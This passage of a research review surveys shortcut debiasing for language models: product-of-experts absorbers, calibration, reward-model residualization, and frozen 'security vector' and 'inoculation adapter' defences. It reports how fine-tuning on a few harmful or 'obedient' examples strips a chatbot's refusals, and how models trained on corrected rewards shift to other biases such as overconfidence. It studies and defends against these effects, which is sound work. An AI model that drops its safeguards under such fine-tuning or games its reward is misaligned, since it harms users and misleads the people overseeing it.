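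In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, absorbing one shortcut mostly didn't protect against another. With a hypothesis-only absorber, BERT gained 1.7 points on MNLI Hard but lost 1.5 on HANS. With an overlap absorber, it gained 4.4 on HANS but only 0.4 on MNLI Hard. With both, it gained 6.2 on HANS and 1.1 on MNLI Hard.

By contrast, He and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier raised BERT's F1 on the first kind of non-entailed HANS pair from 8 to 80, even though the classifier contains no information about overlap. It's hard to say which result to believe, because HANS scores vary a lot between training runs of the same model. He and colleagues' table gives no spread, whereas the 61.9% and 66.3% in the table above are averages of four runs.

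Some evidence suggests that debiasing also helps on data that nobody designed to expose a shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten other datasets with different shortcuts. Product of experts improved results on all ten, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. However, they tuned the strength of the debiasing on validation data from each new dataset, which a developer can't do for data that hasn't arrived.

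### Shortcuts nobody has named

The small network that Sanh and colleagues used in place of a hand-built bias-only model behaves almost exactly like an overlap detector on HANS. It gets 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs. It scores 67% on MNLI, so it has also learned a good deal that works on ordinary data.

Training BERT in a product with this weak model raised its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 27% to 56%, but lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs from 98% to 81%. Average accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, about the same as the 67.9% Clark and colleagues got with a hand-built overlap model. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%.

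Results elsewhere were less impressive. Accuracy on MNLI Hard fell slightly, from 77.0% to 76.5%, even though the weak model had picked up the negation shortcut. Accuracy on FEVER Symmetric rose by 4.8 points, half the gain Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got with a claim-only model, and accuracy on ordinary FEVER fell by 3.6 points. On Adversarial SQuAD, F1 rose only from 54.0 to 54.9, while on ordinary SQuAD it fell from 88.7 to 83.1.

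To recover some of the lost performance, Sanh and colleagues added the main model's ordinary loss to the product's loss, with a weight of 0.3. This brought MNLI back to 83.3% and left HANS at 67.9% on average. On SQuAD it improved both scores, to 56.8 on the adversarial questions and 86.5 on the ordinary ones. They suggest that the weak model had learned useful things about SQuAD as well as shortcuts, so the main model did better when it could also learn some of those useful things.

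A weak model can be as large as the main model if it is trained on little data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a full-sized copy of the main model on very few examples. They had first added a code to some MNLI sentences, and the code usually indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT got 100% on test pairs where the code was right and almost 0% on pairs where it was wrong, so it had learned the code well before it learned the task.

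The shallow copy also has to be confident, because a product of experts gives the most weight to examples that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most of the copy's predictions had a probability of around 0.4, barely above chance for three labels. Three passes through 2,000 examples made its predictions much more confident.

The product reached 68.5% on HANS and 80.7% on MNLI with a copy of this kind as the bias-only model. Utama and colleagues also tried paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The out-of-distribution test, PAWS, contains pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. On PAWS, the F1 score for pairs that aren't paraphrases rose from 18 to 69, compared with 61 when they used a hand-built overlap model. But the F1 score for true paraphrases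 in the ordinary Quora data fell from 88 to 77, while with the hand-built model it fell only to 84.

The larger drop in MNLI accuracy makes sense if the shallow copy absorbs several shortcuts at once, plus part of the real task. Utama and colleagues therefore flattened its predictions gradually during training, so that the main model learned more from the easy examples towards the end. MNLI accuracy rose to 81.9%, but HANS accuracy fell to 66.8%. Like the mixed loss, this method recovers ordinary accuracy but loses some of the robustness.

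### How weak should the weak model be?

Sanh and colleagues varied the size of the weak model from 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, the main model got better on non-entailed HANS pairs and worse on MNLI. With the largest weak model, the main model had learned very little except to avoid the answer "entailment". It got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed pairs, for an average of 50%. On MNLI it got 28%, which is worse than guessing.

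A larger weak model gets more examples right with confidence, whether it uses the shortcut or compares the sentences properly. The product of experts reduces the main model's training on all of these examples.

So the method needs a model strong enough to learn the shortcut but too weak to learn the task. A developer would notice the extreme case on ordinary validation data, because 28% accuracy on MNLI is clearly too low. But they couldn't use that data to choose the best of the smaller sizes, because in-distribution accuracy falls steadily as robustness improves.

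Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, changed what the weak model learns instead of its size. An ordinary classifier's probabilities must add up to one, so evidence against two labels raises the probability of the third. If a sentence pair has no negation and little overlap, the weak model may confidently choose "neutral" even though no shortcut points to it. The product then treats a good training example as one that a shortcut can solve.

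Their solution is to train a small yes-or-no classifier, called a *bias expert*, for each label. MNLI has three labels: contradiction, entailment and neutral. When training the contradiction expert, they give more weight to contradictions that were easy for an earlier weak model, and to examples of the other labels that were hard for it. This concentrates the expert on the shortcuts for its own label. A softmax then combines the experts' outputs into one set of probabilities, which replaces the bias-only model's output in the usual product.

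| Test | Ordinary BERT | Sanh and colleagues' method | Bias experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| FEVER Symmetric | 63.1 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 46.4 | 58.1 |
| Quora questions | 91.0 | 88.0 | 86.8 |

Part of the improvement on HANS and PAWS comes from accepting a larger drop in performance on ordinary data. For a fairer comparison, Jeon and colleagues trained the experts for fewer steps, which made them less biased. With 10,000 steps, the main model scored 83.3% on MNLI, matching Sanh and colleagues' method, and 71.0% on HANS, 3 points higher. Both parts of the design contributed, as the HANS score was 68.5% without the separate classifiers and 70.0% without the weighting.

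Tuning is a concern here too. Jeon and colleagues set the weighting strength to 0.2 for MNLI, and their HANS score starts to fall above 0.2, so HANS may have influenced the choice. They note that most out-of-distribution datasets have no validation set and leave the problem to future work. However, their HANS score depended less on this setting than earlier methods' scores did on theirs.

### Finding the exceptions without absorbing anything

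Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also used a first model's mistakes, but only to choose which examples to emphasise, so their method is reweighting rather than absorption. They trained a model normally for a limited time and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second model on the same data, with each listed example repeated several times.

The measure of success was *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. In one dataset, pictures of waterbirds usually have water in the background and pictures of landbirds usually have land, so the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The other datasets link hair colour to gender, negation to contradiction, and toxic comments to mentions of particular demographic groups.

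Across the four datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points, while overall accuracy fell by 4.2. The worst-group gain closed 75% of the gap to group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group but requires a group label for every training example. These gains aren't comparable with those on HANS, because worst-group accuracy leaves out the groups that got worse.

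Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main model and keeps updating the example weights. Their fixed list worked better, and they say that interleaved updates tend to make training unstable. This is slight evidence for finishing the biased model first, but it concerns reweighting, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got good results from training both parts of a product together.

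*Just Train Twice* doesn't require knowing the shortcut during training, but it does for validation. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first round and the number of repeats using a small validation set with group labels, and they found those labels essential. Somebody still has to name the shortcut and label a few hundred or thousand examples, though this is less work than labelling everything. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, reports better results with only one setting to tune, but also uses group labels, at least for validation.

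### Results since 2025

The scores above are dated, since BERT was released in 2018. Two recent papers show how well the method works now, but neither gives strong evidence about large models.

Mathew trained a 14-million-parameter network on SNLI, which scored 89.1% with debiasing and 89.3% without. The debiased model agreed with a hypothesis-only model on 45% of the test examples, down from 49.85%. Because the training method is a form of reweighting, these results are weak evidence about how a true product of experts would perform.

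Agreement is also an awkward measure of reliance on a shortcut, because even a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. In Mathew's results table, the hypothesis-only model is 45.8% accurate, so a perfect classifier would agree with it 45.8% of the time. The debiased model's agreement is already at about that level, and the ordinary model's is 4 points higher. This fits the claim that debiasing reduced the use of giveaways, but agreement can't show any further reduction.

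Mathew's other accuracy figure for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7%, can't belong to this comparison, because a model that accurate and a classifier with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree on at least 46.8% of examples.

Mathew's out-of-distribution evidence is thin. The gains were 1.6 to 3.3 points on purpose-built tests of 200 to 500 examples per category. Mathew did not use a standard test set such as HANS or SNLI Hard. On 150 SNLI examples with both negation and high overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. Mathew recommends a debiasing strength of 1.5, but the graph comparing strengths shows simulated results.

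Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, short for divergence-based regularisation, took a different approach and tested it on the standard sets. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and find the three words in each example that most influence its answer.
2. Train a small bias-only model on those words alone, and use its confidence to estimate how much the example depends on a shortcut.
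3. Mask the three words with a probability that rises with this estimate.
4. Train the main model on the original examples, with a penalty when its predictions for the original and masked versions differ.

The bias-only model here determines how often an example is masked, and its answers are never used in the main model's prediction. BERT's accuracy stayed at 84.5% on MNLI, while it rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 77.0% to 78.8% on MNLI Hard. It lost 0.3 points on the Quora questions and gained 8.3 on PAWS. The bias experts gained 10 points on HANS and 25 on PAWS, but lost 2 on MNLI and 4 on the Quora questions. The better method depends on how often the model will be used on cases where the shortcut fails.

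Li and colleagues also report results on two versions of the Symmetric test, which makes the older FEVER results easier to compare. Ordinary BERT scores 55.1% on the first version and 63.1% on the second. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues originally reported that their product of experts gained 9.8 points over a baseline of 56.5%. Utama and colleagues list that method at 66.2% and credit it with a gain of 3.1 points over a baseline of 63.1%. The smaller gain appears to come from comparing a score on the first version with a baseline on the second.

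All of these experiments train BERT, which is far smaller than current chatbots, to choose among a few labels. Li and colleagues designed their method for models of this kind and leave large language models such as Llama 2 and Mistral to future work.

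## When does absorption fail?

A product of experts removes from the main model whatever the bias-only model predicts, whether right or wrong. It works best when the bias-only model has learned the shortcut accurately and nothing else. If the bias-only model overstates the shortcut, the main model learns the opposite bias. If the bias-only model has learned part of the real task, the main model fails to learn that part. These errors even raise the score on one well-known benchmark.

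### The shortcut is more reliable in some examples than in others

Clark and colleagues built artificial shortcuts by adding a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis, which let them control how the shortcut related to the label. The bias-only model used only this token. There were three versions of the training data:

- *Indicator*: the token names the right label 80% of the time.
- *Excluder*: the token names the right label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out.
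- *Dependent*: a second token, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether to trust the one at the start. In 80% of examples the end token is "0" and the start token names the right label 90% of the time. In the rest, the end token is "1" and the start token is random.

The start token is random in the out-of-distribution test. The model in the last row of the table was also trained with random start tokens, so it had no shortcut to learn.

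| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Plain product | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| No shortcut in the data | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

All the methods work on the Indicator data, but reweighting mostly fails on the Excluder data, where nearly every example gets the same weight. The product of experts still helps there. Suppose the token rules out contradiction, so the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.03 and the other two labels 0.485 each. Training then pushes an untrained main model by +0.515 on the right label, −0.485 on the other plausible label and only −0.03 on contradiction. These pushes mostly train the model to tell the two plausible labels apart, and do little to teach it what the token rules out.

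The plain product does worst on the Dependent data. When the end token was "1", the main model gave the label named by the start token an average probability of 22.5%. The start token is random in these examples, so an unbiased model would give that label 33%. The end token indicated that the bias-only model was unreliable, and the main model had learned to use this to cancel the bias-only prediction in advance.

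The division rule of Xiong and colleagues explains the error. The bias-only model can't see the end token, so it can only use the start token's average reliability. It gives about 79% to the label the start token names and about 11% to each of the others. When the end token is "1", the correct probability is 33% for each label. Dividing 33% by the bias-only probabilities and rescaling leaves about 6% for the named label if the sentences themselves give no evidence. When the end token is "0", the correct probability for the named label is 90%, and the same calculation leaves about 55%. So a bias-only model that is right on average makes the main model predict against the shortcut in some examples and partly follow it in others.

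The learned mixin, which has an adjustable gate on the bias-only model, avoided this. The gate was 0.00 when the end token was "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model gave the named label 34.5%.

### The bias-only model is overconfident

The same thing can happen with a shortcut of constant reliability if the bias-only model overestimates or underestimates that reliability. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time.

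Suppose there are two labels and a cue points to the right one 80% of the time, but the bias-only model gives the cued label 95%. The cue justifies odds of 4 to 1, and the bias-only model supplies 19 to 1. For the product to match the data, the main model must make up the difference. With no other evidence, its best log-odds for the cued label are

ln 4 − ln 19 ≈ 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.56

which is a probability of about 17%. A model that ignored the cue would give 50%. This is *overcompensation*: the main model leans against the shortcut because the absorber supplies too much of it. Used alone, this main model won't choose the cued label unless the other evidence makes that label more than 83% likely. A steering vector that supplies too much of a trait could in principle have the same effect.

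An underconfident bias-only model causes the opposite problem. If it gives the cued label a probability of only 60%, the main model minimizes its loss by giving that label about 73%, so the main model learns most of the shortcut.

Xiong and colleagues prove two results for two equally common labels. First, once the calibration error passes a threshold, the debiased model's accuracy falls as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the right label is uncertain, as it often is in language inference. Second, the debiased model's answer differs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that best answer more probability than the whole input justifies. In the example, the input justifies 80% and the bias-only model gives 95%, so the debiased model switches to the other label. Overconfidence can therefore lower accuracy on in-distribution data too.

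They found that the usual bias-only models for MNLI and FEVER were poorly calibrated, and tried two standard corrections. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's logits by a single fitted number, which changes its confidence but not its answers. *Dirichlet calibration* fits a more flexible transformation and can change the answers as well. These are their results with the plain product, averaged over five runs:

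| Bias-only model | Test | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | HANS | 68.1 | 69.1 | 70.7 |
| Word overlap | MNLI | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| Shallow copy of the main model | HANS | 69.0 | 69.9 | 70.7 |
| Shallow copy of the main model | MNLI | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| Claim only | FEVER Symmetric, first version | 62.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 |

Better calibration doesn't account for all of the larger gains from Dirichlet calibration, which also made the bias-only models more accurate. Temperature scaling is the cleaner test, and it gained only about 1 point on each out-of-distribution set. On HANS, that gain is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points with the overlap model.

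The gains in MNLI accuracy are more consistent, and they fit the second theorem. The theorem also fits an exception, in which the hypothesis-only model was *under*confident and correcting it lowered MNLI accuracy slightly, from 83.2% to 82.7% with Dirichlet calibration. Calibration lowered the learned mixin's HANS score from 65.5% to 62.7%, and results on image classification were inconsistent. Calibrating the bias-only model takes little compute and is usually worth doing, but miscalibration explains only a small part of the gap between debiased models and ideal ones.

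### The gate closes

The learned mixin can adapt to a shortcut whose reliability varies, but its gate can also fall to nearly zero, in which case the main model learns the shortcut. The loss does little to prevent this, because for any gate value g, the combined prediction fits the data perfectly if the main model's probabilities are proportional to p(c | x) / bᵍ. This gives the debiased model at g = 1 and an ordinary model that has learned the whole shortcut at g = 0. Both have the same loss, so the outcome depends on which solution training reaches.

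In Clark and colleagues' synthetic experiments, training produced a useful gate, but it did not on the version of TriviaQA-CP without questions about places. There, the gate value averaged 0.25 and the main model scored no better than with ordinary training. The entropy penalty raised the average gate value to 5.01.

But the penalty favours a sharp bias-only prediction whether or not it is right. In the visual question answering data, the typical answer to a question beginning "What kind of" is "pizza". For "What kind of birds are in the picture?", the learned mixin correctly set the gate to 0.00 without the penalty, but the gate was 1.89 with it. The main model must then counteract a confident prediction of "pizza" for a picture of seagulls. The penalty has to be strong enough to keep the gate from closing, but not so strong that it encourages the main model to overcompensate.

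### The absorber learns part of the real task

Under the division rule, the bias-only model can also be too good. If its predictions equal p(c | x), the best predictions from the whole input, dividing by them leaves every label equally likely, and the main model learns nothing. The largest weak model in Sanh and colleagues' experiments came close to this extreme. In milder cases, the main model loses only some useful training.

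Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, argue that a right answer from the biased model doesn't show that the main model would have used a shortcut. The main model may reach the same answer in a different way, and then reducing the example's influence wastes good data. Their remedy is to compare which words each model relies on:

1. For each token, they measure how sensitive the model's answer is to that token, using the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding.
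2. They do this for both models and compute the cosine similarity ρ of the two lists of scores. It is 1 when the models rely on the same words in the same proportions.
3. They mix the product's loss with the main model's ordinary loss: L = ρ\* · L(product) + α(1 − ρ\*) · L(ordinary).

Here α is a fixed weight and ρ\* is an adjusted similarity. When the combined prediction is confident and right, ρ\* is about equal to ρ, so the main model still learns from an easy example if it relies on different words. When the combined prediction is badly wrong, ρ\* is close to 1 and the product's loss applies in full, so the exceptions to the shortcut keep their strong influence.

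With the kind of weak model Sanh and colleagues used, the plain product scored 81.1% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS. Modarressi and colleagues' word comparison raised these scores to 82.8% and 68.1%. Ordinary BERT scored 84.7% and 62.9%, so the word comparison recovered almost half of the MNLI accuracy lost by the plain product without reducing robustness. Mixing the two losses in fixed proportions, as Sanh and colleagues did, recovered more on MNLI (83.3%) but lowered HANS to 66.6%. On FEVER Symmetric, the word comparison added 1.8 points to the score of a fixed mixture, about the size of the variation between runs.

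Modarressi and colleagues reran older debiasing methods because they could not reproduce the published scores. In the rerun, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts scored 63.6% on HANS, only 0.8 points above ordinary BERT. The original paper reported 66.3%.

*When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) shows more directly how useful signal disappears. The paper is about *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train or evaluate the chatbot. These scores often depend on surface features such as length. A common correction, *residualization*, predicts the score from the surface features alone and subtracts that prediction. Unlike a product of experts, residualization changes a finished score and trains no main model. Weon and Kang cite the methods of Clark and colleagues and of He and colleagues as related work on training.

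One experiment used 353 programming problems with four solutions each: correct or buggy, with or without added comments. The reward model preferred a correct solution without comments to a buggy one with comments only 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. After residualization, it did so 58.6% of the time. The effect of comments on the score shrank to about zero, while the score gap between correct and buggy code hardly changed.

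This worked because correct and buggy solutions had comments equally often. Weon and Kang then changed the sample so that correct solutions had comments more and more often, and tested three language models as judges. The judges were good at recognising correct code and showed no overall dependence on comments. But comments now predicted their scores because correct solutions had them more often, so the correction subtracted part of the judges' real ability. When every correct solution had comments and no buggy one did, the correction made the judges prefer the correct solution 27 to 33 percentage points less often. A bias-only model has the same weakness because it learns whatever its features predict, and nothing in the training data separates the misleading part from the useful part.

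Subtraction can also leave the surface cue easier to detect, because a score that is biased against a cue still carries information about it. On SNLI, the correction removed the linear relation between a classifier's scores and the surface predictor's decision, but a more flexible model could then recover that decision from the scores better, with the AUC rising from 0.58 to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

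### There are several shortcuts, or they change

Liu and colleagues (2020) showed how absorbing one shortcut affects others in debiasing for language inference. They trained BERT with bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length, first separately and then with all three in one product of experts.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Overlap | Hypothesis | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
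| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| Pairs that go against hypothesis giveaways | 73.9 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Four general test sets, average | 58.0 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The overlap absorber raised the HANS score by 7 points but lowered the hypothesis test score by almost 4. The hypothesis absorber didn't help on the hypothesis test either. With all three absorbers, the model did worse than ordinary BERT on every test in the table, including HANS.

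Double counting is a likely reason, although Liu and colleagues don't test it. Multiplying several bias-only models assumes that each adds independent evidence, but a hypothesis-only model also has access to the hypothesis's length. Suppose two absorbers each give a label a probability of 80% based on the same cue. Their product gives it odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, when the cue justifies only 4 to 1. The main model then minimizes its training loss by giving that label 20%. Two calibrated absorbers can therefore cause the same overcompensation as one overconfident absorber. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues improved results on both of their tests with two absorbers, so the problem isn't inevitable.

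Liu and colleagues had more success training a separate reweighted model for each of three shortcuts and combining the models' predictions at test time. This scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, better than ordinary BERT on both. Some of the gain may come simply from using three models, which also triples the compute needed to run the method.

An incomplete description of a shortcut can be as harmful as a missing one. In Weon and Kang's code experiment, the reward model rewarded explanatory comments at the start of a function but penalized a single bare comment line. Correcting for length alone raised the effect of the explanatory comments from 0.08 to 0.62 on correct code. Even the fuller correction didn't work reliably on new comment styles. Of the three they tried, it overcorrected one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third.

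The problem also appears when developers train a chatbot on a corrected reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to produce answers that a reward model scored highly, with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift. As with shortcuts, the likely reason is that surface features correlate with quality and with one another, so when a correction stops one feature from raising the reward, the model learns to rely on another.

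Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction of this kind from one that shifts to another bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Distinguishing them requires training a model on the corrected reward, then measuring features of its answers that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes.

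Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, object to removing shortcuts at all, because a shortcut is useful on ordinary data and a developer usually doesn't know in advance which shortcuts will stop working. They train a model with several final layers, called experts, and encourage it to send different inputs to different experts, hoping that each will rely on different features. At test time they either average the experts equally or use a pessimistic rule, which scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it and picks the label with the highest score.

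The pessimistic rule raised BERT's accuracy from 55.2% to 67.2% on HANS and from 36.7% to 55.7% on PAWS, the paraphrase test. It lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 81.0% on MNLI and from 91.5% to 83.8% on the Quora questions. The old trade-off remains, but the developer can switch the rule off without retraining.

Honda and colleagues also chose all their settings on in-distribution data. Under the same restriction, an earlier method, confidence regularisation with a shallow bias-only model, scored 31.0% on PAWS, below ordinary BERT. Some published gains may therefore depend on tuning with data that a developer wouldn't have.

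### The test rewards the wrong thing

The best-known result in this literature is the learned mixin's gain of almost 13 points on VQA-CP, a visual question answering benchmark whose answer frequencies differ between training and test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found a flaw in this benchmark. For each question type, the test set's answer frequencies are roughly the inverse of those in training, so if "yes" is the common answer in training, "no" is common in the test.

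They exploited this with a method that never looks at the image. It finds the question's type from its first few words, then picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were *rare* in training. The table compares it with the trained models:

| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| Learned mixin | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 | 48.8 |
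| Learned mixin with penalty | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 52.0 |
| Random answers, inverted | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 31.8 |

On VQA-CP's yes/no and number questions, random guessing beats every published method in the comparison. It fails on the other questions, which have too many possible answers. Those questions are the better test of whether a model uses the image, and on them the learned mixin gained only 1.6 points, or 3.0 with the penalty. Most of its overall gain came from questions on which a model can score well by overcompensating, that is, by avoiding the answer that was common in training.

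In-distribution scores might have revealed this, but researchers usually obtained them by retraining the model on the ordinary version of the data, where answers are more evenly balanced. Teney and colleagues point out that this tests a different model, which had less of an imbalance to invert. Even so, the learned mixin scored 63.3% on the ordinary data without the penalty and 56.4% with it, so the penalty's 3-point gain on VQA-CP came with a 7-point loss on ordinary data. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on held-out training data and judging methods by the "other" questions.

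Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reached a similar conclusion about a different family of methods, which train a model to attend to the parts of an image that people marked as relevant. These methods raised VQA-CP accuracy from 40.1% to between 48% and 49%, but the gain was the same when Shrestha and colleagues marked irrelevant or random parts instead. They then dropped the markings and penalised the model for giving any answer a high score, on a fixed 1% of the training data. Accuracy reached 48.9%, about the same as the learned mixin without its penalty. They didn't test a product of experts, but their result means that a 9-point gain on this benchmark is weak evidence that a method works for the reason its designers intended.

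A similar doubt applies to any test set made up of the examples that a shortcut model gets wrong, such as the Hard versions of SNLI and MNLI. Weon and Kang show that choosing examples this way favours subtraction. In one simulation, the score didn't depend on the surface feature at all, so there was nothing to correct. Residualization still raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.99 on the chosen examples, but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.75 on the full data. So gains of 1 or 2 points on the Hard sets could come from overcompensation.

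HANS and FEVER Symmetric are safer tests because their labels are balanced, so a model can't raise its average score just by predicting the opposite of what the shortcut suggests. The gains on these datasets are smaller than on VQA-CP, but they are better evidence that absorption works.

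## What if the absorber is a removable part of the language model?

A bias-only model stays outside the main model and changes only the output probabilities. Two groups have instead trained a removable set of weights (a LoRA adapter) to produce the unwanted behaviour, frozen it, and kept it active in a language model during fine-tuning. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) call these weights "security vectors" in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, and Riché and colleagues call theirs "inoculation adapters".

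Of the newer methods, these two are the closest to a frozen bias-only model, but neither paper mentions the similarity. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of data after training, and with "unlearnable examples", images with added noise that keeps models from learning from them. The related-work appendix of the adapters paper comes closer to debiasing by citing *Just Train Twice* and group DRO, but it cites no method with a bias-only model. The paper doesn't cite security vectors either.

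### Security vectors

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests assigns harmful answers a very low probability, so the loss on them is high and fine-tuning on them changes the weights quickly. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat give the worst kind of answer to 23% of harmful test requests.

A security vector makes the harmful answer likely before fine-tuning begins, so training on that answer puts little pressure on the chatbot's own weights.

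Zhou and colleagues trained the vector on 100 very harmful question-and-answer pairs. Write θ for the chatbot's own weights, s for the security vector, and f for the prediction they make together. They first trained s alone, then continued with a nested objective:

min over θ of E[ min over s of L(f(X; θ, s), Y) ]

Here X is a harmful request, Y is the harmful answer and E is the average over the 100 pairs. The inner part updates s several times for each update to θ. The vector therefore learns to supply harmful answers even after the chatbot's weights have started to change, as they will in fine-tuning.

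They then froze the vector as s\* and fine-tuned the chatbot on new data:

θ\* = argmin over θ of E[ L(f(X; θ, s\*), Y) ]

Afterwards they switched the vector off and used f(X; θ\*).

As in a product of experts, the loss depends on a combined prediction but updates only the main model. However, the vector's effect can drift as the weights around it change. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate five times the one they had used to train the vector, the chatbot became more harmful, though still much less so than after ordinary fine-tuning. A new vector trained at the higher rate restored the protection. The test used only 20 harmful requests, but it suggests that a frozen absorber inside the network can stop fitting the rest of the model.

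The table below shows the main results. "Worst answers" is the share of answers to harmful requests that GPT-3.5 gave the highest harmfulness score, averaged over three test sets. The maths column shows accuracy on grade-school problems. Each cell gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first, then for fine-tuning with the security vector.

| Fine-tuning data | Worst answers (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|
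| None | 0 | 22.2 |
| 10 examples of obedience | 60, 0 | 21.2, 22.4 |
| 10 harmful examples | 23, 0 | 21.5, 22.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 47, 0 | 21.0, 21.6 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55, 0 | 19.6, 20.5 |
| Invented profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54, 0 | 19.0, 19.9 |

A vector trained on 100 examples protected the chatbot from 1,000 others, even though the protected chatbot trained for more passes through the data.

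The protected chatbot still learned other things. Both chatbots were trained to recite the details of 100 fictional people in a fixed format, with 1,000 harmful examples mixed in. The protected chatbot got every profile right, and the ordinary one got 97% right. The obedience examples contain nothing harmful, but they train the chatbot to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and follow every instruction. After training on them with the vector, the chatbot used the name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

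Maths accuracy fell as the amount of harmful data grew, with or without the vector, so the vector can't be the main cause of the drop. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the chatbot learned something else from the harmful data that the vector didn't absorb, or that it trained for too many steps. With the vector, accuracy fell by at most a little over 2 points, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

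Zhou and colleagues took the harmful examples for the vector, the fine-tuning and one of the tests from the same dataset, without overlap. They also compared the vector only with ordinary fine-tuning, so their results can't rule out that any extra set of frozen weights would have helped.

### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues tested this directly, with a simpler version of the method and a wider range of traits. It has three steps:

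1. Train an *inoculation adapter* on data that shows only the undesired trait.
2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a new *task adapter* on data that shows both a desired and an undesired trait.
3. Remove the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

If B₁A₁ is the inoculation adapter and B₂A₂ is the task adapter, each adapted weight matrix is W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ during the second step and W + B₂A₂ afterwards. The two adapters add up inside each layer and later layers transform the sum, so there is no simple formula for what the task adapter will learn, like the division rule for a product of experts. But in most of the setups, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second step, which is the first sign of absorption.

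The data always include a desired trait because a method that stopped all learning would also stop the undesired trait. These are the nine setups, with models from five families:

| Model | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
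| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

In the fifth setup, for example, the task data are dangerous answers about extreme sports, translated into French. The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 general conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be blatantly misaligned. Ideally, the final model would give harmless answers in French.

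On average over the nine setups, the adapter suppressed the undesired trait more than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did, but kept less of the desired trait. Removing the undesired concept's directions from the activations during training did worse overall, as did penalising changes to the model's answers on neutral prompts.

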